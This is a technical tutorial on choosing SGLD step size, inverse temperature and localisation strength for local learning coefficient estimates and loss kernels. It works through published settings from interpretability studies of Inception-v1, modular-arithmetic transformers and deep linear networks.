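The constant b, slightly below 1, sets how slowly the average changes, and the small constant a prevents division by zero. Each weight then follows the SGLD update with ε_i in place of ε. If a weight's gradients are typically around 0.01, its ε_i is about 100 times the base value, while for gradients around 1 it is close to the base value. A base step size that works for RMSProp is therefore a poor guide to choosing ε for plain SGLD.

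The pseudocode of Hitchcock and Hoogland starts every v_i at 1, which makes the early steps small. If b is 0.99 and a weight's gradients are around 0.001, the average takes about 1,400 steps to fall from 1 to the level of the squared gradients, during which the weight's step size grows several hundredfold. A loss trace that looks flat after the first hundred steps may rise again later, so the burn-in has to last longer than this adjustment.

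RMSProp also only partly corrects for the ReLU rescaling described earlier. When a unit's incoming weights double, the noise on them should double too. The noise is proportional to √ε, so their step size ε should be four times as large. But their gradients only halve, so RMSProp only doubles the step size, which is half the needed correction on a logarithmic scale.

When the step size depends on the weights, an exact Langevin sampler needs an additional drift term to account for how the step size varies. Hitchcock and Hoogland's version omits this term, which introduces a third source of error, but they still found this sampler the most effective of the five they compared. AdamSGLD, another of the five, averages both the gradient and its square over recent steps.

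### Samplers with momentum

SGLD explores a flat valley by a random walk, so it takes about 100 times as many steps to go 10 times as far. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) gives the weights a momentum p, which carries them in the same direction for several steps before friction slows them down:

p ← (1 − α)p − ε[nβ g + γ(w − w*)] + √(2αε) ξ

w ← w + p

Momentum lasts about 1/α steps, where α is the friction. With α = 1, no momentum carries over between steps, and the update is SGLD with a step size of 2ε. Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode has ε/2 in front of the bracket but the same noise as above. Implemented as written, it would sample with nβ and γ both halved, so the factor is worth checking before using it.

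The stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) adjusts the friction as it runs. In the correct distribution, each component of the momentum has variance ε. The sampler raises the friction when the average squared momentum is above ε and lowers it when the average is below ε. Minibatch noise is one cause of excess momentum, so the thermostat can compensate for it without measuring s². However, it uses a single friction value for the whole network, so it corrects the average excess but cannot remove differences in the excess between weights.

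### Published settings

Researchers have used settings that vary by several orders of magnitude. In the table, the settings for Inception-v1 and the modular-arithmetic transformer come from Adam and colleagues, and those for deep linear networks come from Hitchcock and Hoogland. The modular-arithmetic transformer adds and divides whole numbers modulo 97. The regression transformers learned to fit a linear function to the examples in their input.

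| Network | Chains | Draws per chain | Burn-in | ε | nβ | γ | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1, main kernel | 15 | 500 | 100 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 20 | 4,000 | 256 |
| Inception-v1, 1,000 mislabelled images | 8 | 1,000 | 100 | 1×10⁻⁵ | 20 | 4,000 | 256 |
| Inception-v1, varying γ | 5 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 1×10⁻⁴ | 20 | varied | 256 |
| Modular-arithmetic transformer | 30 | 800 | 200 | 2×10⁻⁷ | 500 | 30,000 | 512 |
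| In-context regression transformers | 8 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 30 | 0.01 | 1,024 |
| Deep linear networks | 1 | 5,000 | 45,000 | swept | 72,382 | 1 | 500 |

For the modular-arithmetic transformer, Adam and colleagues report 30,000 samples after burn-in, but 30 chains of 800 draws give only 24,000. The larger figure probably includes the 200 burn-in steps discarded from each chain, which would bring the total to exactly 30,000.

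Consecutive draws are nearly identical, so the number of draws alone is a poor measure of how well a chain has explored. In a flat direction, where only the Gaussian restrains the chain, draws stay correlated for about 2/(εγ) steps. For the main Inception-v1 kernel this is 10 steps, so a burn-in of 100 is ample and each chain of 500 draws covers the Gaussian's width many times.

For the modular-arithmetic transformer, the memory is about 333 steps, longer than the 200-step burn-in. At the end of the burn-in, the variance in a flat direction has reached only about 70% of its final value, so the early draws lie closer to w* than draws from the stated distribution would. Curvature from the loss would shorten the memory, but with nβ = 500 and γ = 30,000, even halving it requires a curvature of 60.

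The regression transformers are at the opposite extreme. With γ = 0.01, the memory in a flat direction is 4 million steps, but each chain runs for only 4,000. The Gaussian would allow a standard deviation of 10 per weight, but noise alone moves a weight only about √(4,000 × 5×10⁻⁵) = 0.45. In such directions, the length of the chain controls the spread of the draws, and γ has almost no effect. The average loss can still settle, because movement in a perfectly flat direction does not change the loss. But if the valley curves or ends farther out, a longer chain would reach losses that the shorter one missed. Reports of results at a low γ should therefore also state the number of steps.

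### Computing cost and software

The amount of computation depends mostly on what the user records. To compute a loss kernel, Adam and colleagues ran each sampled network on all 10,000 images of interest, but each SGLD step needed gradients for only 256 images. Over 15 chains, recording took 75 million forward passes, compared with about 2.3 million forward and backward passes for sampling. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, recording accounts for over 90% of the total. The ImageNet kernel took three hours on four A100 GPUs.

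Recording every draw is wasteful when neighbouring draws are so similar. With a memory of 10 steps, one could keep every fifth draw, lose relatively little information, and use the saved computation to run longer chains. Storage is manageable in either case, since a table of 7,500 draws by 10,000 losses takes about 300 megabytes at four bytes per number.

Estimating an LLC takes less computation because it needs only the average loss, which the sampler has already computed on each minibatch. Hitchcock and Hoogland average these minibatch losses and subtract the loss of the first minibatch at w*. Averaging the loss at w* over many batches would give a more accurate baseline and take little extra computation. This accuracy matters because nβ multiplies the baseline's error. If per-example losses at w* have a standard deviation of 0.1, a baseline from 500 examples at nβ = 72,382 adds a random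 error of about 320 to the LLC estimate.

They also estimated LLCs for single attention heads in a small four-layer language model. Estimating one head's LLC over the course of training took about 15 minutes on a TPUv4, while training the model took about an hour. For the regression transformers, the estimates took roughly one TPU-hour per training run, compared with three to four hours for the training.

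For models with billions of weights, memory becomes an obstacle before time does. SGLD has to hold the current weights, the gradient and a copy of w*. Chen and Murfet sampled around Pythia-6.9B, for which each of these three arrays takes 27.6 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Together they take 83 gigabytes before counting activations, more than the 80 gigabytes on the largest A100. RMSProp and momentum each add another array of the same size.

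The computing time is more modest. A forward and backward pass takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight and token, so a step on 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens needs about 1.4×10¹⁵ operations. At a sustained 150 trillion operations per second, four chains of 500 steps would take roughly five GPU-hours for sampling alone. Computing a loss kernel over many inputs would take longer.

Storing the weights at 16-bit precision to save memory is risky. In the common bfloat16 format, adjacent representable values near 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart. At the step size used for the modular-arithmetic transformer, the injected noise has a standard deviation of 0.00045, so rounding would erase many of the steps and distort the rest.

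Most users will not need to write the sampler themselves, because the devinterp library, by van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues, implements LLC estimation. Hitchcock and Hoogland used it for their language-model experiments. It helps to check what the temperature and localisation settings mean in any such code, because conventions differ. For example, Furman and Lau write the Gaussian factor without the ½, but their update matches the version with it.

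Two short runs on a single weight, with a small step size, show how the code scales γ and β. With the loss switched off, the draws should have variance 1/γ. A variance of 1/(2γ) means that the code omits the factor of ½ on γ. With the loss w² and γ = 0, the variance should be 1/(2nβ). If it is smaller by a factor of n, the code's input is β and the user has entered nβ.

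## Choosing the temperature

The inverse temperature β determines how far the draws' losses lie above the loss of w*, and so which features of the loss landscape a measurement reflects. For the LLC, singular learning theory gives β = 1/log n. The published settings for transformers use much higher temperatures, and LLC estimates can depend on the temperature chosen.

### The value from theory

The theoretical value comes from the free energy, a quantity that Bayesian statisticians use to compare models:

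F = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

Here φ is the prior, which for the localised posterior is the Gaussian around w*. A low free energy means that many weights near w* fit the data well. Lau and colleagues give its expansion for large n:

F = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + …

where λ is the LLC and m the multiplicity. Anyone who knew F could subtract n L_n(w*), divide by log n and obtain λ to leading order. Computing the integral over millions of weights is impractical, but in 2013 Watanabe showed that a single average over draws can stand in for it.

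To see why, write F(β) for the free energy with nβ in place of n. Its derivative with respect to β is the average of n L_n over draws at that β, and F(0) = 0 because the prior integrates to one. Therefore

F(1) = ∫₀¹ E_β[n L_n(w)] dβ

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, call this identity well known in statistical mechanics. It equates the free energy with the area under the curve of average summed loss against β. The interval has length 1, so the curve's height equals this area at some β in the interval.

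The excess loss λ/(nβ) derived earlier gives the height:

E_β[n L_n(w)] ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ/β

This approximation fails when β is below about 1/n, because the tolerance is then too high for the volume law. Integrating λ/β from 1/n to 1 gives λ log n, so the area is n L_n(w*) + λ log n, which agrees with the expansion of F. The height equals the area when λ/β = λ log n, which gives β = 1/log n. With a million training examples, log n is 13.8 and nβ is 72,382.

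The next term in Lau and colleagues' expansion of the average loss is U_n √(λ log n / 2), where U_n varies with the training sample but does not grow with n. This leaves an error of U_n √(λ/(2 log n)) in the LLC estimate. For λ = 1,000 and a million examples, the square root is about 6, or 0.6% of λ. The error tends to zero as n grows, so the estimator has no bias in the limit, but going from a million examples to a trillion reduces the error by only 29%.

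The result assumes that the loss is a negative log-likelihood that varies analytically with the weights, and that w* is a local minimum of the population loss at least as degenerate as any equally good point nearby. It also assumes "relatively finite variance", which means that all the optimal weights make the same predictions and that the mean of r is at least some fixed positive multiple of the mean of r², where r is an example's loss at w minus its loss at an optimum. These two properties hold whenever the network can represent the data distribution exactly, as in experiments where a deep linear network generates its own labels. Lau and colleagues consider it unclear whether these two properties hold for real data, though they describe the conditions as sufficient rather than necessary.

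An LLC estimate can use values of β other than 1/log n. The estimate multiplies the excess loss λ/(nβ) by nβ, so the temperature cancels wherever the volume law holds. Chen and Murfet point out that Watanabe's theorem also covers β = β₀/log n for fixed values of β₀ other than 1. Under this rule, β tends to zero and nβ tends to infinity as n grows.

At β = 1, the estimate can fail even in a simple case. Suppose w* is a non-degenerate minimum of the population loss and the model fits the data distribution. The training loss has its minimum at a slightly different point, where it is on average d/(2n) lower than at w*. Draws at β = 1 also have a training loss on average d/(2n) above that minimum, so the estimate averages 0 instead of d/2. At other temperatures it averages (1 − β)d/2, which is 93% of the correct value for β = 1/log n and a million examples. The problem disappears if w* is the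 minimum of the training loss. For a trained network, the greater risk is usually that the distribution is too hot.

### What practitioners use

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses nβ = 30 to estimate the LLC of the regression transformers. The table shows how many training examples would make n/log n equal to this and other published values of nβ.

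| Network | nβ used | n for which n/log n equals nβ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 36 |
| Inception-v1 | 20 | 90 |
| In-context regression transformers | 30 | 150 |
| Modular-arithmetic transformer | 500 | 4,170 |

Inception-v1 was therefore sampled at the theoretical temperature for a data set of about 90 images. For the whole ImageNet training set, the theoretical nβ is about 91,000. Carroll and colleagues trained each transformer on 153.6 million sequences, which gives a theoretical nβ of about 8.1 million if n is the number of training sequences.

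The comparison matters more for LLC estimates than for the loss kernels that Adam and colleagues computed at nβ = 20 and 500. Lau and colleagues kept β = 1/log n in their LLC algorithm. They trained ResNet18 on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which gives nβ = 4,621.

Chen and Murfet say that people moved to other temperatures because SGLD is "better behaved" there. In a quadratic valley with a weak Gaussian, dividing nβ by 100 reduces the minibatch noise by a factor of 100 relative to the injected noise. It also allows steps 100 times as large in ε, but the valley becomes 10 times as wide, so the chain still needs the same number of steps to explore it.

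A hotter distribution also reduces the error caused by incomplete training. If the loss at w* is δ above the minimum of its basin, the estimate becomes λ − nβδ. With λ = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the estimate is 276 at nβ = 72,382 and 999.7 at nβ = 30.

Keeping nβ at 30 for data sets of every size makes β₀ fall towards zero as n grows, and Watanabe's limit does not cover that case. The average excess loss stays at λ/30. The estimate may still be useful, but it describes the landscape at that excess loss and need not be close to the LLC.

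### What the temperature changes in the answer

A single weight with loss w⁴ + 0.01w² shows how large the difference can be. Very close to zero the quadratic term dominates, so the LLC is 0.5. Without the Gaussian, draws at nβ = 20 have a standard deviation of 0.27. At that distance the quartic term dominates, and the estimate is 0.26, close to the value of 0.25 for w⁴ alone. At nβ = 72,382 the standard deviation is 0.023 and the estimate is 0.44. Both estimates are computed from exact averages, so a longer chain or a better sampler would not reduce the difference between them.

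Temperature also affects which patterns in the data contribute to the LLC estimate. Carroll and colleagues describe nβ as an effective sample size, because exp(−nβ L_n) is the likelihood of nβ examples whose mean loss is L_n. A pattern that occurs in one example in 1,000 counts as 0.03 examples at nβ = 30 and as 72 examples at nβ = 72,382. Suppose one weight affects only this pattern, and the loss on the pattern has curvature 10 in that weight, so the mean loss has curvature 0.01. With γ = 1, the weight adds 0.12 to the LLC estimate at nβ = 30 and almost the full 0.5 at nβ = 72,382.

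Chen and Murfet develop this idea for sequence models. They put the probability of each continuation given each context in a matrix and apply the singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into patterns, or modes, ranked by strength. In the simplest kind of mode, one sequence always follows another and never follows anything else. The strength of this mode is the square root of the pair's probability, so rarer pairs have weaker modes. In the Pile, a large collection of text, they found a mode in which "to" follows phrases such as "in response" and "in order", and another for closing brackets.

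Their theorem on deleting the weaker modes, introduced earlier, compares two chains with the same starting point and the same injected noise, one for the full distribution and one for the reduced one. With a constant step size, and leaving out terms that can be made arbitrarily small, the two LLC estimates differ by less than

nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB

A bounds how much the deletion changes the gradient of the population loss, and B bounds how much it changes the loss itself. M is the curvature bound from the earlier discussion, and Q bounds how fast the loss can change with the weights. The bound holds with high probability if the minibatches and the data set are large enough, the chains stay in a bounded region, and the network's probabilities in that region never fall below some positive value. nβM must also lie between γ − 2/ε and γ.

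Chen and Murfet consider Q below 10 reasonable, because gradient norms in training runs of language models with 7 and 70 billion weights mostly stayed under 10. With Q = 10, their γ of 300 for Pythia-6.9B, and an illustrative M of 20, the bound is 10A + 20B at nβ = 10 and 98A + 28B at nβ = 14. At nβ = 15 the theorem no longer applies. Keeping the same guarantee in a colder distribution requires deleting fewer modes, so that A and B become smaller. Chen and Murfet conclude from this that temperature acts as a resolution setting, with colder sampling sensitive to finer patterns.

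The conclusion is plausible and agrees with the one-weight calculation above, but the theorem does not prove it, because an upper bound on the difference between two estimates does not show that a colder estimate is affected by the rarer modes. Chen and Murfet present no experiment that varies the temperature, and they note that researchers working on transformers have hardly studied its effect beyond choosing settings.

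### Hot and cold regimes with true and random labels

Maurer and colleagues provide evidence that hot distributions contain information that cold ones lack. They study the interpolation regime, in which a network is large enough to fit even random labels. They use SGLD to train a fully connected network with 400,000 weights on 2,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, once with the true labels and once with random ones. In the cold regime, the training error is close to zero in both cases, so it cannot show which network will do well on new data. In the hot regime, the error is clearly lower with the true labels.

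The integral for the free energy turns this difference into a prediction. Let A now stand for the area under the curve of mean training error against nβ, from zero up to the temperature of interest. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and a draw has zero training error, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected error on new data is at most

2(A + log(2√n/δ)) / n

For 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, an area of 200 gives an error bound of 21%. On random binary labels, every classifier has an expected error of 50%, so the area must normally be at least 490 for the bound to hold. When the lowest training loss is zero, the height of the curve at each nβ is the LLC-style estimate divided by nβ. Each tenfold increase in nβ therefore adds about 2.3 times the average estimate over that range to the area, whereas an LLC estimate at one temperature uses a single point on the curve.

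Computing the area exactly requires exact samples from the Gibbs posterior, but Maurer and colleagues found the known convergence guarantees for Langevin samplers too weak to ensure such samples in practice. They instead calibrated the area heuristically, using the known 50% error on random labels. With this calibration, they report upper bounds close to the test error for true labels on MNIST and two other image data sets, and valid bounds for random labels.

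Two differences limit what this result implies for localised sampling. Their prior is a fixed Gaussian not centred on a trained solution, so the curve describes the whole weight space. Their cold regime begins at nβ = n, which is colder than β = 1/log n and every setting in the table. Still, the result is a reason to treat a hot measurement as informative in its own right and to measure at more than one temperature.

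### Calibrating with a sweep

In practice, users choose nβ together with the step size, by extending the step-size sweep described earlier:

1. Select a few checkpoints from different training runs and different stages of training.
2. Fix γ and run short chains at each checkpoint over a grid of nβ and ε.
3. Plot the LLC estimate against ε, with one curve for each nβ, and look for a range where the curve is flat.
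4. Take the highest nβ that gives a plateau at all the selected checkpoints, then the largest ε on the plateau.
5. Run longer chains at these settings to choose the burn-in and the number of draws.
6. Use the same values for every checkpoint in the comparison.

Carroll and colleagues followed this procedure for their two-layer transformers, which have 2.65 million weights. Their sweep used 1,000 draws after 500 burn-in steps, and the chains diverged at some settings. Among the settings with a plateau, they raised nβ as far as they could towards n/log n, then raised ε to shorten the chains. They therefore chose nβ = 30 and the other settings listed earlier, and ran longer chains for the final estimates.

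A plateau in ε shows that the numerical error is small and that the chain has run long enough for the average loss to settle. The second conclusion is less secure here, because the spread in flat directions depends on chain length, and the final chains were more than twice as long as those in the sweep. The plateau should be checked again at the final length.

If the curve climbs steadily until the chains diverge, it has no plateau, and the estimate depends mainly on the choice of ε. The first remedy is to run longer chains with smaller steps. If doubling the batch size lowers the curve, minibatch noise is part of the problem, and a lower nβ will help. If no setting produces a plateau, the estimate should not be reported as an LLC.

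Plotting the estimate against nβ, with ε on its plateau at each value, is also useful. The volume law predicts a flat curve, which is the best sign that the estimate does not depend on the temperature. A rising curve can mean that the Gaussian confines the draws too tightly at low nβ, or that colder sampling reveals finer structure, as with w⁴ + 0.01w². A falling curve suggests that w* is not at the bottom of its basin, in which case the slope is roughly −δ.

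Settings that suit one checkpoint may fail at another. Lau and colleagues calibrated once for each set of ResNet18 runs, such as those that differed only in learning rate, and used the same settings at every checkpoint. They removed by hand any chains that diverged or gave negative estimates, and they say that such cases were rare and only widened the error bars. Carroll and colleagues also wanted the same settings throughout, so they accepted that the final checkpoints of some runs had not fully converged.

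Networks can be compared using different step sizes if each lies on its plateau, but they should be compared at the same temperature, because different temperatures can reverse their order. For example, a weight with loss |w|³ has an estimate of 0.33 at every temperature. The weight with loss w⁴ + 0.01w² has an estimate of 0.26 at nβ = 20, where it appears more degenerate than the first, and 0.44 at nβ = 72,382, where it appears less degenerate. The 1/log n rule does not prevent this, because its nβ depends on the amount of data, rising from 8,686 for 100,000 examples to 72,382 for a million. Anyone comparing networks trained on different amounts of data should therefore use the same nβ for all of them, and repeat the comparison at a second value to see whether the order holds.

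## Choosing how tightly to hold samples near the trained weights

Carroll and colleagues did not include the localisation strength γ in their calibration sweep. Published values range from 0.01 in their study to 30,000 in the modular-arithmetic experiment by Adam and colleagues. If γ is too high, an LLC estimate misses most of the curvature near w*. Changing γ can also change which images a loss kernel groups together.

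### Why the sampler has to stay near w*

Without the Gaussian, a chain can drift to another low-loss region, and its later draws then come from that region. Even if a perfectly flat direction doesn't lead to another region, the samples keep spreading along it for as long as the chain runs, because the noise adds variance ε at every step.

Drifting can also make the sampler unstable. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. The gradient of such a loss can grow much faster than the distance from w*, so a step size that works near w* may overshoot farther out. For a single weight with loss w⁴, at nβ = 20 and ε = 5×10⁻⁵, the gradient step lands farther from zero than it started whenever |w| exceeds about 32. At nβ = 72,382 and the same step size, the threshold is about 0.53.

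A third problem arises when w* is not a minimum, as with most checkpoints from the middle of training. Carroll and colleagues note that one can still compute the LLC estimate there, and they report stable values after careful calibration, particularly of γ. The choice of γ matters because the chain moves downhill from w* until the pull back towards w* balances the gradient. If the gradient at w* has norm 0.3 and the loss has no curvature in that direction, this movement lowers the LLC estimate by (nβ)² × 0.3²/γ. With nβ = 30, the estimate falls by 0.27 at γ = 300 and by 81 at γ = 1.

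### The effect on a quadratic loss

These problems all favour a high γ, but a high γ biases the LLC estimate. Suppose the loss near w* is exactly quadratic, with curvatures h_i. Each direction then has the variance 1/(nβh_i + γ) given earlier, and raises the mean loss by half its curvature times that variance. Multiplying the total by nβ gives the LLC estimate:

½ Σᵢ nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ)

Carroll and colleagues describe the LLC as an effective parameter count that accounts for degeneracy. In the formula, each direction counts as a fraction of a parameter, and the fraction approaches 1 only when nβh_i is much larger than γ.

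In an example with three directions of curvature 1,000, 10 and 0, sampled at nβ = 20, the true LLC is 1 because two of the directions are curved.

| Curvature | Contribution at γ = 1 | Contribution at γ = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.44 |

At γ = 4,000, the estimate misses almost all of the second direction's contribution. A longer chain would give the same estimate, because the error comes from the value of γ rather than from the sampling.

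The bias can also reverse the order of two networks' estimated LLCs, even when both use the same γ. Suppose one network has 100 directions with curvature 1,000, another has 300 directions with curvature 10, and all their other directions are flat. Their LLCs are 50 and 150. With nβ = 20 and γ = 4,000, the estimates are 42 and 7, so the second network appears to have the lower LLC.

The formula is a quadratic approximation, not a published result, and is of little use for degenerate directions. For the loss w⁴, the curvature at w* is zero and the LLC is 0.25. At nβ = 20, the exact average gives an estimate of 0.23 with γ = 1 and 0.000004 with γ = 4,000. The stronger Gaussian keeps the draws so close to w* that they never reach the part of the valley where the loss rises.

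### What the published settings imply

The loss outweighs the Gaussian only in directions where the curvature h exceeds γ/(nβ). A direction with exactly that curvature contributes half of what it should to the LLC estimate. The table gives this threshold for four published settings, along with the number of steps over which the Gaussian's pull acts.

| Network | Threshold γ/(nβ) | Steps for the pull to act, 2/(εγ) | Steps per chain, with burn-in |
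|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1, main kernel | 200 | 10 | 600 |
| Modular-arithmetic transformer | 60 | 333 | 1,000 |
| In-context regression transformers | 3×10⁻⁴ | 4 million | 4,000 |
| Deep linear networks | 1.4×10⁻⁵ | 2/ε (ε was swept) | 50,000 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of more than 10 million. The two lowest were used to estimate LLCs, where a high threshold would cause bias, and the two highest were used for loss kernels.

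A threshold of 200 is still high. The only measured curvature mentioned so far is about 150, which Chen and Murfet cite for a small ResNet. If Inception-v1 had no higher curvature than that, the Gaussian would outweigh the loss in every direction. The draws would have 43% less variance in a direction with curvature 150 than in a flat one, but only 5% less in a direction with curvature 10, and most of the distribution would be hard to tell apart from Gaussian noise around w*. Anyone who describes such draws as samples from the low-loss set should check their losses, because a strong Gaussian can keep losses low simply by allowing little movement.

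### When the length of the chain sets the spread

The threshold assumes that the chain has run long enough to reach the localised density. After t steps from w*, the variance in a flat direction is approximately

(1/γ)(1 − exp(−εγt))

Once εγt is well above 1, this is 1/γ, as intended. While εγt is well below 1, it is about εt, which does not depend on γ.

The regression transformers are the clearest case, since εγt is only 0.002 at the end of a chain. Carroll and colleagues print the density with γ/2 multiplying the squared distance, which gives the table's figure of 4 million steps. Their printed update has half the pull that this density implies, which would raise the figure to 8 million. The discrepancy hardly matters for chains of 4,000 steps.

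In such a run, the loss has time to affect how samples spread along a direction only if the curvature there is above roughly 1/(nβεt). For the regression transformers this cutoff is 0.17, about 500 times the threshold in the table. Under the stated density, a direction with curvature 0.01 should contribute 0.48 to the LLC estimate, but by the end of a chain it contributes 0.03.

The chain length also limits how far a sampler can move down a slope. In the earlier example with gradient norm 0.3, setting γ = 0.01 would eventually lower the LLC estimate by 8,100, but after 4,000 steps at ε = 5×10⁻⁵ the reduction is only about 8. Short chains may therefore partly explain why the estimates that Carroll and colleagues obtained at such a low γ were stable.

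Deep linear networks probably behave similarly under plain SGLD. With γ = 1, the pull takes effect within 50,000 steps only if ε is above 4×10⁻⁵. At nβ = 72,382, a step size that large is stable only if no curvature exceeds about 1.4. Hitchcock and Hoogland leave open what determines a chain's "effective support", the region it covers in practice, and they consider the question central to explaining why these samplers work. The calculation above partly answers it for flat directions, where the region is about √(εt) wide.

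Limiting the spread by chain length helps LLC estimates because steep directions keep nearly their full contribution. In a direction with 10 times the relevant threshold curvature, a Gaussian at equilibrium reduces the contribution by 9%, while a limited chain length reduces it by less than 0.01%. However, the draws no longer come from the stated density, and their spread in flat directions changes with the step size even if nβ, γ and the number of steps stay the same.

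### How far the draws lie from w*

If samples vary along d flat directions with variance 1/γ in each, their typical distance from w* is √(d/γ). For a network with 7 million weights, roughly the size of Inception-v1, this distance is about 42 at γ = 4,000, although a single weight typically moves by only 0.016. Nearly all samples have a distance from w* within 0.1% of this value, because the random variations average out over so many directions. The Gaussian therefore behaves much like the ball it replaced in the theory, with a radius of √(d/γ), since nearly all uniform draws from a ball of that dimension also lie close to its surface.

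For the regression transformers, which have 2.65 million weights, γ = 0.01 would allow samples to move about 16,000 from the trained weights if every direction were flat, but chains of 4,000 steps allow only about 730.

A distance of 42 is by itself a poor guide to how much the network changes, because in millions of dimensions a random displacement is almost perpendicular to any particular gradient. If the gradient of one example's loss has norm G, a displacement drawn from the Gaussian changes that loss by about G/√γ to first order, whatever the number of weights. With G = 10 and γ = 4,000, the change is about 0.16. The mean loss over the training set rises by about the sum of the curvatures divided by 2γ, so a sum of 4,000 would give a rise of 0.5. Adding Gaussian noise of variance 1/γ to w* a few times and running the network measures both changes directly, which gives a rough idea of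 whether a proposed γ is reasonable before any long chain is run.

The same γ holds some layers more tightly than others, relative to the size of their weights. A movement of 0.016 is small for a weight of 0.5 but large for a weight of 0.01. Rescaling makes this worse, as in the one-unit network. When γ is high enough for the Gaussian to dominate, the output for an input of 1 has a variance of about 25/γ at (3, 4) and 40/γ at (6, 2), although the network computes the same function at both points. A loss kernel would make the network look more sensitive to weight changes at (6, 2).

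### Colour and category in Inception-v1

Adam and colleagues varied γ while sampling around Inception-v1 and compared the resulting loss kernels. For each image, they found the 30 images whose losses were most correlated with its own, and measured how often these neighbours shared some property with it. They divided this rate by the rate expected by chance to get a "lift", which is above 1 if the property helps to explain the grouping.

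One property was colour. They averaged the red, green and blue values over all the pixels in each image and grouped the images by these averages. The other was position in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy in which different breeds of dog share a parent category. They left out pairs of images with the same label because these pairs would have raised the second measure automatically.

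At low γ, neighbours tended to share a colour. As γ rose, the lift for colour fell and the lift for WordNet category rose sharply. At γ = 100, the least correlated images also showed a colour pattern, and blue images had particularly low correlations with orange ones. At γ = 1,300, the colours were distributed much more evenly. Among animal images, a higher γ also strengthened correlations between closely related categories relative to those between distant ones.

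Adam and colleagues compared whole kernels using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 for two kernels with the same structure and does not depend on their overall scale. They report that the kernel stabilises between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500. Their main kernel used γ = 4,000, which is above that range, so a separate check is needed to see whether it agrees with the kernels in the range.

The quadratic formula may explain the change from colour to category. To first order, a direction adds g_i g_i′/(nβh_i + γ) to the covariance between two inputs, where g_i and g_i′ are the gradients of their losses in that direction. If the squared gradients are about as large as the curvature, as they are when a model fits its data distribution, the direction typically contributes h_i/(nβh_i + γ). At nβ = 20, a direction with curvature 1,000 then contributes about 1.5 times as much as one with curvature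 10 when γ = 100, and 7 times as much when γ = 1,300. So at high γ the covariance comes mostly from steep directions, while at low γ many weakly curved ones also contribute. Category might depend mostly on the steep directions and colour on the others, but the experiment does not test this. At low γ the weights also move farther, so the first-order approximation may fail.

The formula also suggests a less favourable explanation for the stability at high γ. Once γ is much larger than nβh in every direction, the draws form a round cloud, and raising γ further only shrinks it. CKA does not depend on scale, so the kernels agree. As γ increases from 900 to 1,500, the threshold γ/(nβ) rises from 45 to 75. If few directions have a curvature above 45, the kernels could be stable because the loss has little influence on them.

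Sampling error is another complication. At γ = 100, draws in a flat direction stay correlated for about 200 steps, so a chain of 1,200 draws covers only six correlation periods. At γ = 1,300, the period is 15 steps and a chain covers about 80 periods. This fits the faster convergence that Adam and colleagues found at higher γ, and it means some of the disagreement between low-γ kernels may be noise. But noise alone would not make neighbours share a colour, so that result is more convincing. Burn-in lasted 10 times the correlation period at γ = 100, so γ rather than chain length set the spread.

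### A choice of scale or a weakness

One can treat γ as a choice of scale. A network may respond similarly to two images under small changes to its weights and differently under larger ones, and both are facts about the network. On this view, the colour groups at γ = 100 are as real as the animal categories at γ = 1,300, and no single γ is correct. Inception-v1 surely uses colour, and a method that found only categories would miss this. The user's task is then to state γ and show how the result changes with it.

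The objection is that a user can choose the γ that gives the answer they hoped for. Adam and colleagues list dependence on γ as a limitation of their method. They also use agreement with WordNet as evidence that the kernel finds meaningful structure, and this agreement increases with γ. If someone selects γ because it makes the kernel match WordNet, the match is no longer independent evidence. The microscope comparison is also flawed because γ applies to distance in raw weights, so rescaling a layer changes the effective magnification without changing the function the network computes.

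For LLC estimates, the dependence on γ is a weakness, because the LLC itself does not depend on γ. For loss kernels, interpreting γ as a scale is reasonable if the chains have reached equilibrium and the user reports several values of γ. A conclusion that appears at only one value is a finding about that value. The best evidence would come from choosing γ without looking at the labels, for example by fixing the average rise in loss in advance, and then comparing the kernel with WordNet.

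### Setting γ in practice

The following procedure covers both uses:

1. Multiply ε, γ and the number of burn-in steps. A product of 3 means that the variance in flat directions has reached 95% of its final value. A product far below 1 means that the chain length sets the spread.
2. For an LLC, start with a high γ and lower it until the estimate stops rising. Lengthen the chains as γ falls, so that the product stays above 3 if this is affordable.
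3. If the estimate falls or becomes negative at low γ, look for a drop in the loss trace. The chain may be sliding downhill from w* or moving to another region, and a higher γ will limit this.
4. For a loss kernel, compute it at several values of γ and compare both the CKA and the nearest neighbours of a few inputs.
5. Repeat any comparison between checkpoints at a second γ.

Step 2 may not produce a plateau. For example, a network with a million weights might have curvature 100 in 10,000 directions and 0.01 in the rest. At nβ = 20, the quadratic formula gives an LLC estimate of about 1,700 for γ = 4,000, 87,000 for γ = 1 and 476,000 for γ = 0.01, while the true value is 500,000. Many weakly curved directions can together add more to the LLC than a few steep ones, and each reduction in γ includes more of their contribution in the estimate. It is then better to report the estimate at each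 γ than to call any one of them the LLC.

### Sampling only part of the network

The user can also impose locality by limiting which weights move. They select a component, such as one attention head, keep every other weight at its trained value, and sample only the component's weights from the localised posterior. Wang and colleagues (2025) call an LLC estimated this way a refined LLC, and Hitchcock and Hoogland used a weight-refined version for the attention heads mentioned earlier.

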